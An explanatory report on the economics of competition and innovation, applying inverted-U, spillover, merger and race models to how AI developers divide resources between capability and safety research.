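This total peaks when n₀ = √((h² + 2π₁)/3), if some strength of competition produces that rate. Below the peak, the extra research by level firms outweighs the discouragement of laggards, but above it the discouragement is larger because so many industries have a laggard.

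The table applies these formulas to an industry where h is 0.3 and an innovation halves the unit cost, so that π₁ is half of the industry's sales.

| | Perfect collusion (Δ = 0.5) | Partial collusion (Δ = 0.75) | Price war (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's research rate | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Laggard's research rate | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Share of industries that are level | 42% | 33% | 27% |
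| Innovations per industry per year, including copying | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 13% | 15% | 17% |

Innovation peaks at an intermediate level of competition, but research spending keeps rising as competition increases, because each increase in a level firm's research rate costs more than the last. A study that measured spending could therefore miss a fall in innovation. When these formulas produce an inverted U, it is shallow, with innovation rising by at most about 10 per cent before the peak and falling by at most about 6 per cent after it. In this example, there would be no inverted U if h were above about 0.47, where competition would increase innovation throughout, or below about 0.14, where it would reduce innovation throughout.

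### Patents of listed British firms

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues matched the US patents of 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange to the firms' accounts, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They weighted each patent by the number of later patents that cited it, since many patents are worth little. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average Lerner index. Because company accounts don't report marginal cost, Aghion and colleagues approximated the Lerner index by operating profit, less an estimated cost of capital, as a share of sales. A score of 0.95 means that firms kept, on average, five pence of every pound of sales.

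The fitted curve rose and then fell, even after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. It peaked at a score of about 0.947, close to the median of 0.95, so there were many observations on each side. The curve predicts that an industry at the lowest score in the data, 0.87, would produce 30 per cent as many weighted patents as one at the peak, and an industry at the highest score, 0.99, would produce 69 per cent as many. These differences are far larger than the simple model can explain.

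Innovation can also cause market power, since a firm with a better product can charge more for it. Aghion and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of competition with policy changes that hit industries at different times. These were the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Single Market and orders by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which affected brewing in 1986, for example. They also used data on the same industries in France and the United States. The curve hardly changed, with its peak at about 0.94.

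The data also supported two further predictions, that technology gaps between firms would be wider in more competitive industries and that the inverted U would be steeper where firms were technologically closer. But when Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the inverted U was not statistically significant. British firms did not have to report research spending before 1990, so the sample for this test was much smaller.

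### Other researchers, other curves

In *Innovation and competition* (2012), Correa reanalysed the British data and found that competition and innovation rose together from 1973 to 1982 but were unrelated from 1983 to 1994. One possible reason is that a single federal court took over American patent appeals in October 1982. Economists have argued that firms then obtained more patents of lower quality. If so, a patent from 1990 may not measure the same thing as one from 1975.

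Correa (2011), a doctoral thesis, also questioned the policy changes. Governments often privatise a company to make it cut costs, so privatisation could affect innovation other than through competition. The full set of 36 instruments (the policy changes and foreign data) failed a statistical test for this problem. With the nine that passed, the peak moved to about 0.88, so innovation fell as competition rose over almost the whole range of the data. Correa advised caution because neither set predicted competition well.

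Gelman, a statistician, raised a simpler objection in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). The raw data looked like a curve that flattens out, a shape that the formula fitted by Aghion and colleagues does not allow. Gelman then fitted a more flexible curve in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025) and still found a probability of over 99 per cent that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases. But this result depended on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also remained unconvinced that weighted patents measure innovation or that profit margins measure competition.

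Results from American data conflict. Hashmi (2011) found that innovation rose with competition, and suggested that this was because American rivals were technologically closer than British ones. A later version of the same paper, *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi 2013), used different instruments, relying on exchange rates to isolate changes in competition. It found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased, and suggested that American rivals were technologically further apart than British ones. The inverted-U model can accommodate both results, which makes it hard to use for prediction.

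Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, reported faster technological progress in more competitive American industries, measured by either patents or productivity. The productivity result is valuable because it doesn't depend on firms' willingness to patent. Cincera, Ince and Santos (2019), however, found an inverted U between competition and research spending among the world's largest corporate research spenders from 2007 to 2016. Their sample is closer to the large technology companies that compete in AI, but research spending doesn't show what the research was for.

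Together, these studies make it unlikely that one curve fits every industry. Their evidence that more competition increases innovation where competition is weak is stronger than their evidence for any particular point at which it starts to reduce innovation.

### An experiment with students

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) set the strength of competition themselves, which avoided the problems of patents and profit margins. They paired up 204 people in Zurich, mostly students, to play a game based on the model. In each round, the leader earned 200 points and the laggard nothing. Level players earned 100 points each without competition and nothing under full competition. A player could pay for a chance of moving up a step, and a 40 per cent chance cost 96 points. Laggards had their chance raised by 30 percentage points for free, to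 represent copying.

In games likely to last many rounds, level players bought a chance of innovating about 10 percentage points higher under full competition than without it. In short games, the difference was about 6 points. Laggards bought a lower chance under full competition, especially in short games. Competition discouraged them less in long games because they could hope to catch up and later pull ahead.

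Both of the model's effects therefore appeared when only competition changed. But total innovation rose with competition, so the experiment did not reproduce the falling half of the curve. It also gave players only one kind of research, and every successful step moved them up, which safety research doesn't always do for an AI developer.

### Can safety research help a developer escape?

A developer can escape competition only through research that gives it an edge. More reliable AI agents could win business clients from an equally capable rival, so stronger competition might encourage research on reliability. Protection against misuse gives no edge unless someone rewards it. Without that reward, even a price war between equally capable developers would give them no more reason to study it.

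The British evidence also relies on patents, which are a poor measure of safety research. As Correa's thesis notes, many firms prefer secrecy to patenting, so patents capture only part of their research. Much safety work, such as a test that reveals a dangerous ability or a decision to delay a release, produces nothing to patent. A count of AI patents would also include methods for making models more capable, so it could rise while safety research shrank.

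There are also no data on where frontier AI lies on the curve, if there is one. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss, about 3 per cent of revenue, would give it a score of about 1.03 before subtracting the cost of capital, which is more competitive than any British industry in the sample. But a developer with a textbook Lerner index of 0.6, as in the earlier example, would score 0.4, which is less competitive than any of them. The accounting version of the index is especially misleading for AI because research expenses reduce operating profit. A developer that doubled its research spending would appear to face more competition even if its rivals had changed nothing.

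A score from another country would not help either. In Hashmi's 2011 data, the average American industry scored 0.76, well below the lowest British score. Someone using the British peak as a target would conclude that nearly all of American manufacturing needed more competition, although Hashmi's 2013 results suggest the opposite.

Frontier developers often overtake one another, and rivals seem to catch up quickly, so the industry looks fairly level and h may be high. In the model, a higher h moves the peak towards stronger competition, which suggests, as a rough guess, that consolidation would reduce total AI research. But the model always has two firms and varies only how hard they compete. It doesn't cover a merger that leaves one firm without rivals, or show how much Δ would change if four developers became three.

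### More research, less of it on safety

Even if consolidation reduced total research, safety research could increase. The amount of research and its direction are separate decisions, and competition can affect them differently.

Suppose two level developers each employ researchers to work on capability and safety. If a firm has x people working on capability, one more adds $900 million/x to its expected profit by making the firm more likely to pull ahead. If it has y people working on safety, one more adds $700 million/y by preventing costly failures. Good researchers and the chips they need are scarce, so each hire costs more than the last: one more researcher costs $1 million for every 100 the firm already employs. Each firm then hires 225 people for capability and 175 for safety, because one more of either kind would add $4 million and cost $4 million.

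So far, the two firms have split the leader's profit equally when they are level. If a price war wipes out the profits of level firms, the gain from pulling ahead doubles from half of the leader's profit to all of it, and one more capability researcher adds $1,800 million/x. The value of safety research stays the same. Each firm now hires 360 people for capability and 140 for safety, and one more of either would add $5 million, the same as the cost of hiring them.

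| Researchers at both firms | Level firms share the leader's profit | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 450 | 720 |
| Safety | 350 | 280 |
| Total | 800 | 1,000 |
| Safety's share | 44% | 28% |

Total research rises by a quarter while safety research falls by a fifth, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less. Competition has made capability research more valuable, so the firms bid up the cost of the people and chips that both kinds of research need. If they could hire any number of researchers at a fixed cost, they would expand capability research without cutting safety research.

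The outcome also changes if customers reward safety. If the price war led customers to choose the safer of two equally cheap models, and this doubled the value of safety research too, the firms would employ about 495 safety researchers between them. With these numbers, competition has to raise the value of safety research by about 30 per cent to keep the original 350. The value of reliability research might rise that much at a developer with many business clients, but the value of research that protects only outsiders probably would not.

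## Safety research that rivals can copy, and what a merger changes

When a developer pays for safety research, rivals that did not pay for it may benefit too. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and a method for testing one model often works on another. Economists call this benefit to rivals a spillover.

Suppose a new testing method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of three developers $60 million. Together they would save $180 million, but no developer would recover the cost by itself, so none would fund the method. If two of them merged and kept testing two separate models, the merged firm would save $120 million and would fund the method, which the third developer could then copy for free. But if the merged firm dropped one of its models, it would save only $60 million and would not fund the method.

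The three developers could instead split the cost. Each would pay about $33 million and come out $27 million ahead. But each would do better if the other two paid, because it would then save $60 million without paying anything. If all three wait for the others to pay, nobody develops the method. Selling licences would not help, because rivals can copy the method without buying one.

### When firms do more research together

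In this example, copying does the inventor no harm. It can do harm when research lowers the cost of each unit sold, because a rival with lower costs takes customers. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. Firm 1's unit cost is

A − x₁ − βx₂,

where A is the cost without research, x₁ and x₂ are the cost reductions that the two firms' own research achieves, and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. If the price is a − bQ when the firms sell Q units in total, firm 1 sells

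q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

The term (2β − 1)x₂ is the effect of the rival's research. A firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. If firm 2's research cuts firm 2's cost by $1, it also cuts firm 1's cost by β dollars. Firm 1 then gains 2β sales from its own lower cost for each sale it loses because of firm 2's lower cost, so its sales rise overall when β is above one half.

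Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect on each other. Firms that choose it jointly but still compete for customers take the effect into account, so they do more research than they would separately when β is above one half, and less when β is below one half.

The table applies the model to the earlier market in which buyers purchase 100 − P million units and the unit cost starts at $60. It assumes that a firm pays $2x² million to cut its unit cost by x dollars.

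| | Separate research | Joint research, separate sales | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost cut from each firm's own research, β = 0.2 | $4.55 | $2.90 | $3.30 |
| Price, β = 0.2 | $69.70 | $71.01 | $78.02 |
| Cost cut from each firm's own research, β = 0.8 | $3.03 | $4.88 | $5.64 |
| Price, β = 0.8 | $69.70 | $67.48 | $74.92 |

With the larger spillover, the merger produces the most research, because a firm without competitors keeps more of the value of its research. But customers pay about $5 more than they would if the firms stayed separate, whereas joint research lowers the price. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected their result for small spillovers. A full merger leads to more research than separate firms would do only when β is above about 0.41. Even the merged firm does too little research to maximize the combined gains of buyers and firms, which would take a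 cost cut of $15.13 when β is 0.8.

The erratum also suggests that generic research spills over more than work on a specific product. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users might work on every developer's models, while a filter tuned to one product might be useless elsewhere. Firms can raise the spillover, β, by agreeing to share results. In the example, two firms with a natural spillover of 0.2 would each aim for a cost cut of $4.55 if they chose separately, and $5.71 if they set up a joint laboratory and shared everything.

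The threshold of one half applies to research that helps a firm win customers. A rival that copies a method of protecting outsiders wins few customers with it, so the inventor loses little by sharing it. If liability or regulation made developers pay for such protection, they would do more research jointly than separately even with a small spillover.

### What a merged firm counts differently

A merger changes how the two firms treat spillovers and also ends competition between them. Jullien and Lefouili (2018), in *Horizontal Mergers and Innovation*, describe several effects on innovation, which can work in opposite directions.

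| Change after the merger | Usual effect on research |
|---|---|
| Customers whom one product takes from the other no longer count as a gain | Less |
| Higher margins make each new customer worth more | More |
| The firm sells fewer units, so a higher margin on each unit is worth less | Less |
| One half's research helps the other half, which now counts as a gain | More |
| Research teams combine their knowledge and equipment | More |

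In several models, a merger's negative effects outweigh its positive ones. In the simulations in *Horizontal mergers and product innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2018), higher prices encouraged research, but the merged firm's reluctance to take customers from itself reduced research by more. Motta and Tarantino (2021) found, in *The effect of horizontal mergers, when firms compete in prices and investments*, that a merger always lowers the industry's total investment unless it makes the firms more efficient. That exception matters for safety research because, in an earlier version of the paper (2018), they count sharing research results within the merged firm as an efficiency gain.

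Other models show that a merger can increase research even without such gains. In *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026), two firms each try to develop a new product. Suppose one successful product earns $100 million and a merged firm with two would earn $120 million, so the second success adds $20 million. If two successful rivals would earn $30 million each, an independent firm gains more from the second success than the merged firm does, and the merger reduces research. If a price war would leave the rivals only $10 million each, the independent firm gains less, and the merger increases research.

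According to D'Annunzio and colleagues, Denicolò and Polo (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the returns to research diminish only moderately as spending grows, a merged firm may do better by concentrating its spending in one of its laboratories, and the chance of success can rise. Both results concern mergers that leave a single firm. When a third firm remains, D'Annunzio and colleagues find that softer competition gives that firm a stronger incentive to innovate, but consumers were still worse off from the merger in every simulation.

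Spillovers can turn a merger that reduces research into one that increases it. Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili (2024), in *Mergers and Demand-Enhancing Innovation*, consider mergers that cut production costs by just enough to keep prices unchanged if research stays the same. The effect on research then depends on two ratios. The price diversion ratio is the share of customers lost through a price rise who go to the merger partner. The innovation diversion ratio, d, is the share of customers gained through a better product who come from the partner. Research rises if the price ratio is the larger of the two. When a fraction λ of each improvement spills over, the innovation ratio becomes

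(d − λ) / (1 − λd).

If the price ratio is 0.3 and d is 0.4, the merger reduces research when nothing spills over. If a fifth of each improvement spills over to rivals, the innovation ratio falls to about 0.22 and the merger increases research.

Most of the effects in the table work through sales, so they are weak for research that protects only outsiders. The main gains would come from spillovers and combined teams, and developers could get both through joint research without raising prices.

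Evidence from real mergers is limited. Motta and Tarantino cite a study by Genakos and colleagues that used data on mobile telephone companies to predict the effects of going from four operators to three. The study predicted that prices and investment per firm would rise, but found no evidence of a change in total investment.

### Projects that the buyer closes

Drug companies sometimes buy a competing research project to stop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects, many of which changed owners. Projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to remain in development if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of illness in the same way than if it did not. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where the buyer had more profit to protect.

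Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor in 2013 and did not develop it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind. Buyers might instead have wanted to hire the researchers, but only 22 per cent of the inventors at acquired firms went to work for the buyer, and they did not become more productive. The overall effect on society is unclear, because the prospect of selling to a large company may also encourage people to start new projects.

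An AI safety technique usually improves a developer's model and rarely competes with it, so the developer has less reason to shelve it than a drug company has to shelve a competing drug. But a developer might buy a company that tests models for the whole industry and end its testing of rivals' models. If most of the company's researchers then left, as the inventors of acquired drugs did, the buyer might also gain less safety expertise than it paid for.

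### Three teams or one

Separate research can waste money on repeated work, but it can also improve the chance that someone succeeds. Suppose one team has a 30 per cent chance of finding a technique. If three teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 per cent.

If all three use the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 per cent and two of the teams add nothing. If their attempts are equally likely to be independent or identical, the chance is about 48 per cent.

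The number of developers that attempt safety research depends on whether rivals can copy the result. Suppose, as in the opening example, that an attempt costs $15 million and the technique would save each developer $60 million. If rivals can't copy it, each developer's own attempt has an expected value of $18 million, which is more than it costs, so all three try. If rivals can copy it freely, a second attempt raises the chance that anyone succeeds by only 21 percentage points. That is worth $12.6 million to the developer paying for it, which is less than the cost, so only one developer makes an attempt, and each would prefer that another do it.

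| | Independent attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three rivals that can't copy one another | 3 | 66% |
| Three rivals that can copy freely | 1 | 30% |
| Joint programme for all three | 4 | 76% |
| One merged firm with a single model | 1 | 30% |

The joint programme does best because it counts the savings of all three developers and shares any success with them. Without copying, a technique may reach only the developer that found it. A merged firm that kept three models would make the same four attempts as the joint programme.

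These figures assume that a single programme can make its attempts as different as those of separate firms. Managers might instead put every team on the approach they like best. Bourreau and colleagues cite models by Letina and by Gilbert in which a merger reduces the variety of research projects. Separate AI developers' projects may also be less varied than the number of developers suggests, since their researchers read the same papers and train similar models.

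### What AI developers share

Developers already share some safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal evaluations on each other's models, as Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Each could benefit from tests that its rival had paid to develop, and from testers who did not share its assumptions. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, so it could not have prevented the release of a dangerous model.

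In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information. Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public, so outsiders can't easily tell which methods the members share. Some information is available to everyone, such as OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which let rivals study a serious failure without suffering one themselves.

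A developer can have a financial reason to give a safety method away, because a rival's accident could lead governments to shut down the whole industry. For a developer worth $1.2 trillion, reducing the chance of a shutdown by 0.01 percentage points is worth $120 million. The developer has less reason to share a method that also makes models more reliable, because sharing it would help rivals win customers. Developers therefore have more reason to share warnings about misuse than techniques that make their AI agents work better.

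### Joint research and antitrust law

Joint research could provide many of the benefits of a merger while leaving customers a choice of supplier. In Motta and Tarantino's 2018 model, firms that choose their investments jointly but set prices separately invest at least as much as independent firms and charge no more, so consumers are better off than under any merger that harms them. But in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that choose research jointly may agree to do less of it when spillovers are small, which gives competition authorities a reason for caution.

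American law leaves developers unsure how far they can cooperate. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a challenge, but the risk of an investigation or a private lawsuit may still deter developers. In December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had offered a safe harbour for joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A project that included most frontier developers could hardly meet that condition.

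The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection by requiring courts to weigh the benefits of joint research carried out under a contract. Firms that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead expects the act to cover the joint design of safety tests, but not an agreement to pause development, because it excludes restrictions on output. A developer that paused on its own would face little antitrust risk, and developers that paused because a law required it would face none.

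## Dividing resources between speed and safety as developers multiply

Shared research can reduce the resources that safety requires, but each developer still has to divide its staff and computing power between safety and getting ahead of its rivals. Economists have modelled this choice as a race in which the first to finish wins most of the profit and a disaster at any one developer ruins them all. A developer that moves resources from safety to speed gets the full benefit of its better chance of winning, while its rivals bear part of the added danger. In most of these models, adding developers increases the danger, but in some an extra rival makes the race safer.

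### Teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

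Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by δ. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Each team in a larger field wins less often, so it pays for its shortcuts less often.

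In this formula, halving the enmity makes the race safer by the same amount as halving the number of teams. A developer that owns part of its rival, as Google owns part of Anthropic, loses less when the rival wins. Cross-ownership could therefore make a race safer without a merger.

An extra team can reduce the danger if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams then take full precautions because they expect to win anyway, and only weak teams take risks. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is one half, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

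| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts matter as much as capability (µ = 1) | 56% | 72% |
| Capability matters far more (µ = 6) | 2.1% | 0.5% |

In the second row, a disaster can happen only if every team is weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two. But at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk is already below about 5 per cent, so this exception gives little support for keeping many teams in a dangerous race.

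### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

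Above a critical number, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and that a disaster costs every firm 200. If the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever wins, the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that stays out while another wins can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80, so each firm would rather be the winner, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

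A worse potential disaster would not deter these firms. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the expected loss is the same for winner and loser, so it cancels when a firm compares the two. In the example, winning is worth 60 more than losing whether a disaster costs 200 or 2,000. But the loss cancels only if the firm cannot affect the risk. If the firm could lower the chance of disaster from 40 to 35 per cent by staying out, it would still race when a disaster cost 200. When a disaster cost 2,000, it would stay out even if it were certain to win, because it would expect to lose 700 by staying out and 740 by racing.

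Tan proposes making the firm that causes a disaster liable for it, or making the winner share the prize. Liability is the weaker remedy because no developer could pay for a catastrophe on this scale. Sharing the prize works without the need to collect damages afterwards, and it has the same effect as lowering e in Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. A limit on chips could therefore make a concentrated industry less careful. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and capability. A merger could both reduce the number of competitors and leave the merged firm with more resources, if it kept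 those of both firms. Before subsidising any firm, a government would need to know whether its industry was above or below the critical number.

### When two rivals are worse than five

Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In this model, every developer finishes a product, and the products then compete for a prize. A developer can make its product stronger by loosening the restrictions on it, but a catastrophe follows if the least restricted product crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. A developer that is more careful than its rivals therefore weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so all developers end up with equally loose restrictions.

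Let a catastrophe cost each developer 1 and let winning be worth w. A developer gains by loosening its restrictions by another 1 per cent unless this lowers the chance of survival by at least

α × (N − 1) × w / (N × (N + w))

per cent, where N is the number of developers and α measures how strongly the better product is favoured. The table gives this figure when α is 1. A higher figure means that developers tolerate more danger.

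| Number of developers | Winning worth a fifth of the cost of catastrophe | Winning worth ten times the cost of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.53 |

Polborn concludes that recklessness is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a contest with many competitors. The first column supports this. But by the same formula, three developers are more reckless than two whenever the gain from winning exceeds the loss from a catastrophe. That condition may seem absurd if the catastrophe is human extinction, but it is less so for shareholders who can lose only their investment and would lose most of it anyway if a rival won.

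The level of danger also depends only on the developer that values winning most. If two careful developers merged, the most reckless one would still determine it, and in the first column that developer would be more reckless than before. A merger that replaced the most reckless managers with careful ones could make the whole industry safer.

### Three developers with and without a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, worked out how much a race could accelerate development between the point when an AI model automates machine-learning engineering and the point when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Danger grows with capability, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so a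 slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

Developers slow down as long as another month of delay removes enough hazard, the accumulated danger of a catastrophe. The least reduction that persuades a racing developer to accept the month is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If a single rule set every developer's pace to maximise their joint profit, the necessary reduction would be only r.

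Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 7.5 per cent and a π of one half. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it causes, which raises the reduction in hazard needed to justify a delay from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. The prize it can take from its rivals adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of 8.25 per cent. A racing developer therefore rejects a delay unless it would remove 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

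| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These numbers are illustrative, not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

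The share of the gap due to the prize for speed depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it after developers count all the danger they cause closes only 39 per cent. The effects of the prize and the ignored danger multiply each other, because a developer that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in the case with less danger.

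The table probably exaggerates how much a merger would help. Gan gives every developer its own computing power, so going from three developers to two removes a third of the industry's chips. A merged firm would usually keep both firms' chips and could move faster with the same research share. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers. Four or five racing developers would put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability and 5 per cent into safety, leaving none to serve customers. That is hard to imagine for firms with revenues as large as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

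The table also assumes that extra developers add danger only by making everyone race harder. If each one instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive from the prize is greatest with three developers and weaker with more. Developers may then slow down as rivals enter, as in Polborn's first column, but the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers.

Gan finds that developers would also slow to the common rule's pace if each published its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would fully share the danger that its research added to. This is the extreme case of the spillovers described in the previous section. In practice, developers would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published. Gan treats the danger as loss of control, so the calculation also leaves out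 how open publication might help people who want to misuse AI.

### Safety rules that leave speed free

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each developer would still gain just as much from speeding up.

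The audits might still lead developers to spend more on safety. Gan calculates that if all three developers had to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent. Without that rule, part of the benefit is lost because a safer race tempts developers to go faster, and they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of computing power. This again leaves no computing power for serving customers, so real developers would probably speed up less and the benefit would be larger. Even a fall of 21 percentage points would be large for a policy that doesn't limit speed.

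A single developer's restraint achieves less. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, a firm in that model that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model with N developers, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each developer keeps when it loses. Any prize is large enough with two developers, but with four it must be worth more than eight times what a loser keeps. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread in a concentrated industry, which is a better argument for consolidation than the size of the risks in the table.

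A common rule on speed would be an agreement between competitors, so it would raise the same antitrust problem that makes developers wary of joint research. Gan distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. Under the rule, customers would get more of the industry's computing power but would wait years longer for better AI systems. Since the model has no prices or demand, it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Any developer that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning, so the rule would need inspectors.

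### When rivals hold back

Two firms that care only about profit may slow down without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can change its speed at any time, while the safe level of capability rises steadily. When the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 30 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 20 per cent, so that each gains about 10 per cent when both race. If safety advances at half of full speed, firms that keep pace with it give up about 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. If racing also carries a constant yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent, both firms earn more by waiting for safety than by racing forever. A firm that pulled ahead would risk its own profit for a brief lead, because its rival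 would soon follow.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and that a permanent race can't be an equilibrium when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is easier when safety advances quickly and when firms are patient. Because each firm's own speed affects the danger, these results explain how real rivals might hold back where Tan's would not. But the firms count only their own lost profit, so they may race even when everyone else would find the danger intolerable. The safe level also rises at the same rate regardless of what the firms spend, so the model can't show whether rivalry reduces their safety budgets.

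Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can't restart once they stop. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. Both always do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

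Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, an e of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own and 42 per cent when each knows both. Their teams choose safety only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can't offer to slow down if the rival does. Frontier developers can observe and respond to each other over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to transparency. Rivals may also delay a release to learn from another firm's mistakes, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026).

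### Falling behind in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. But unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

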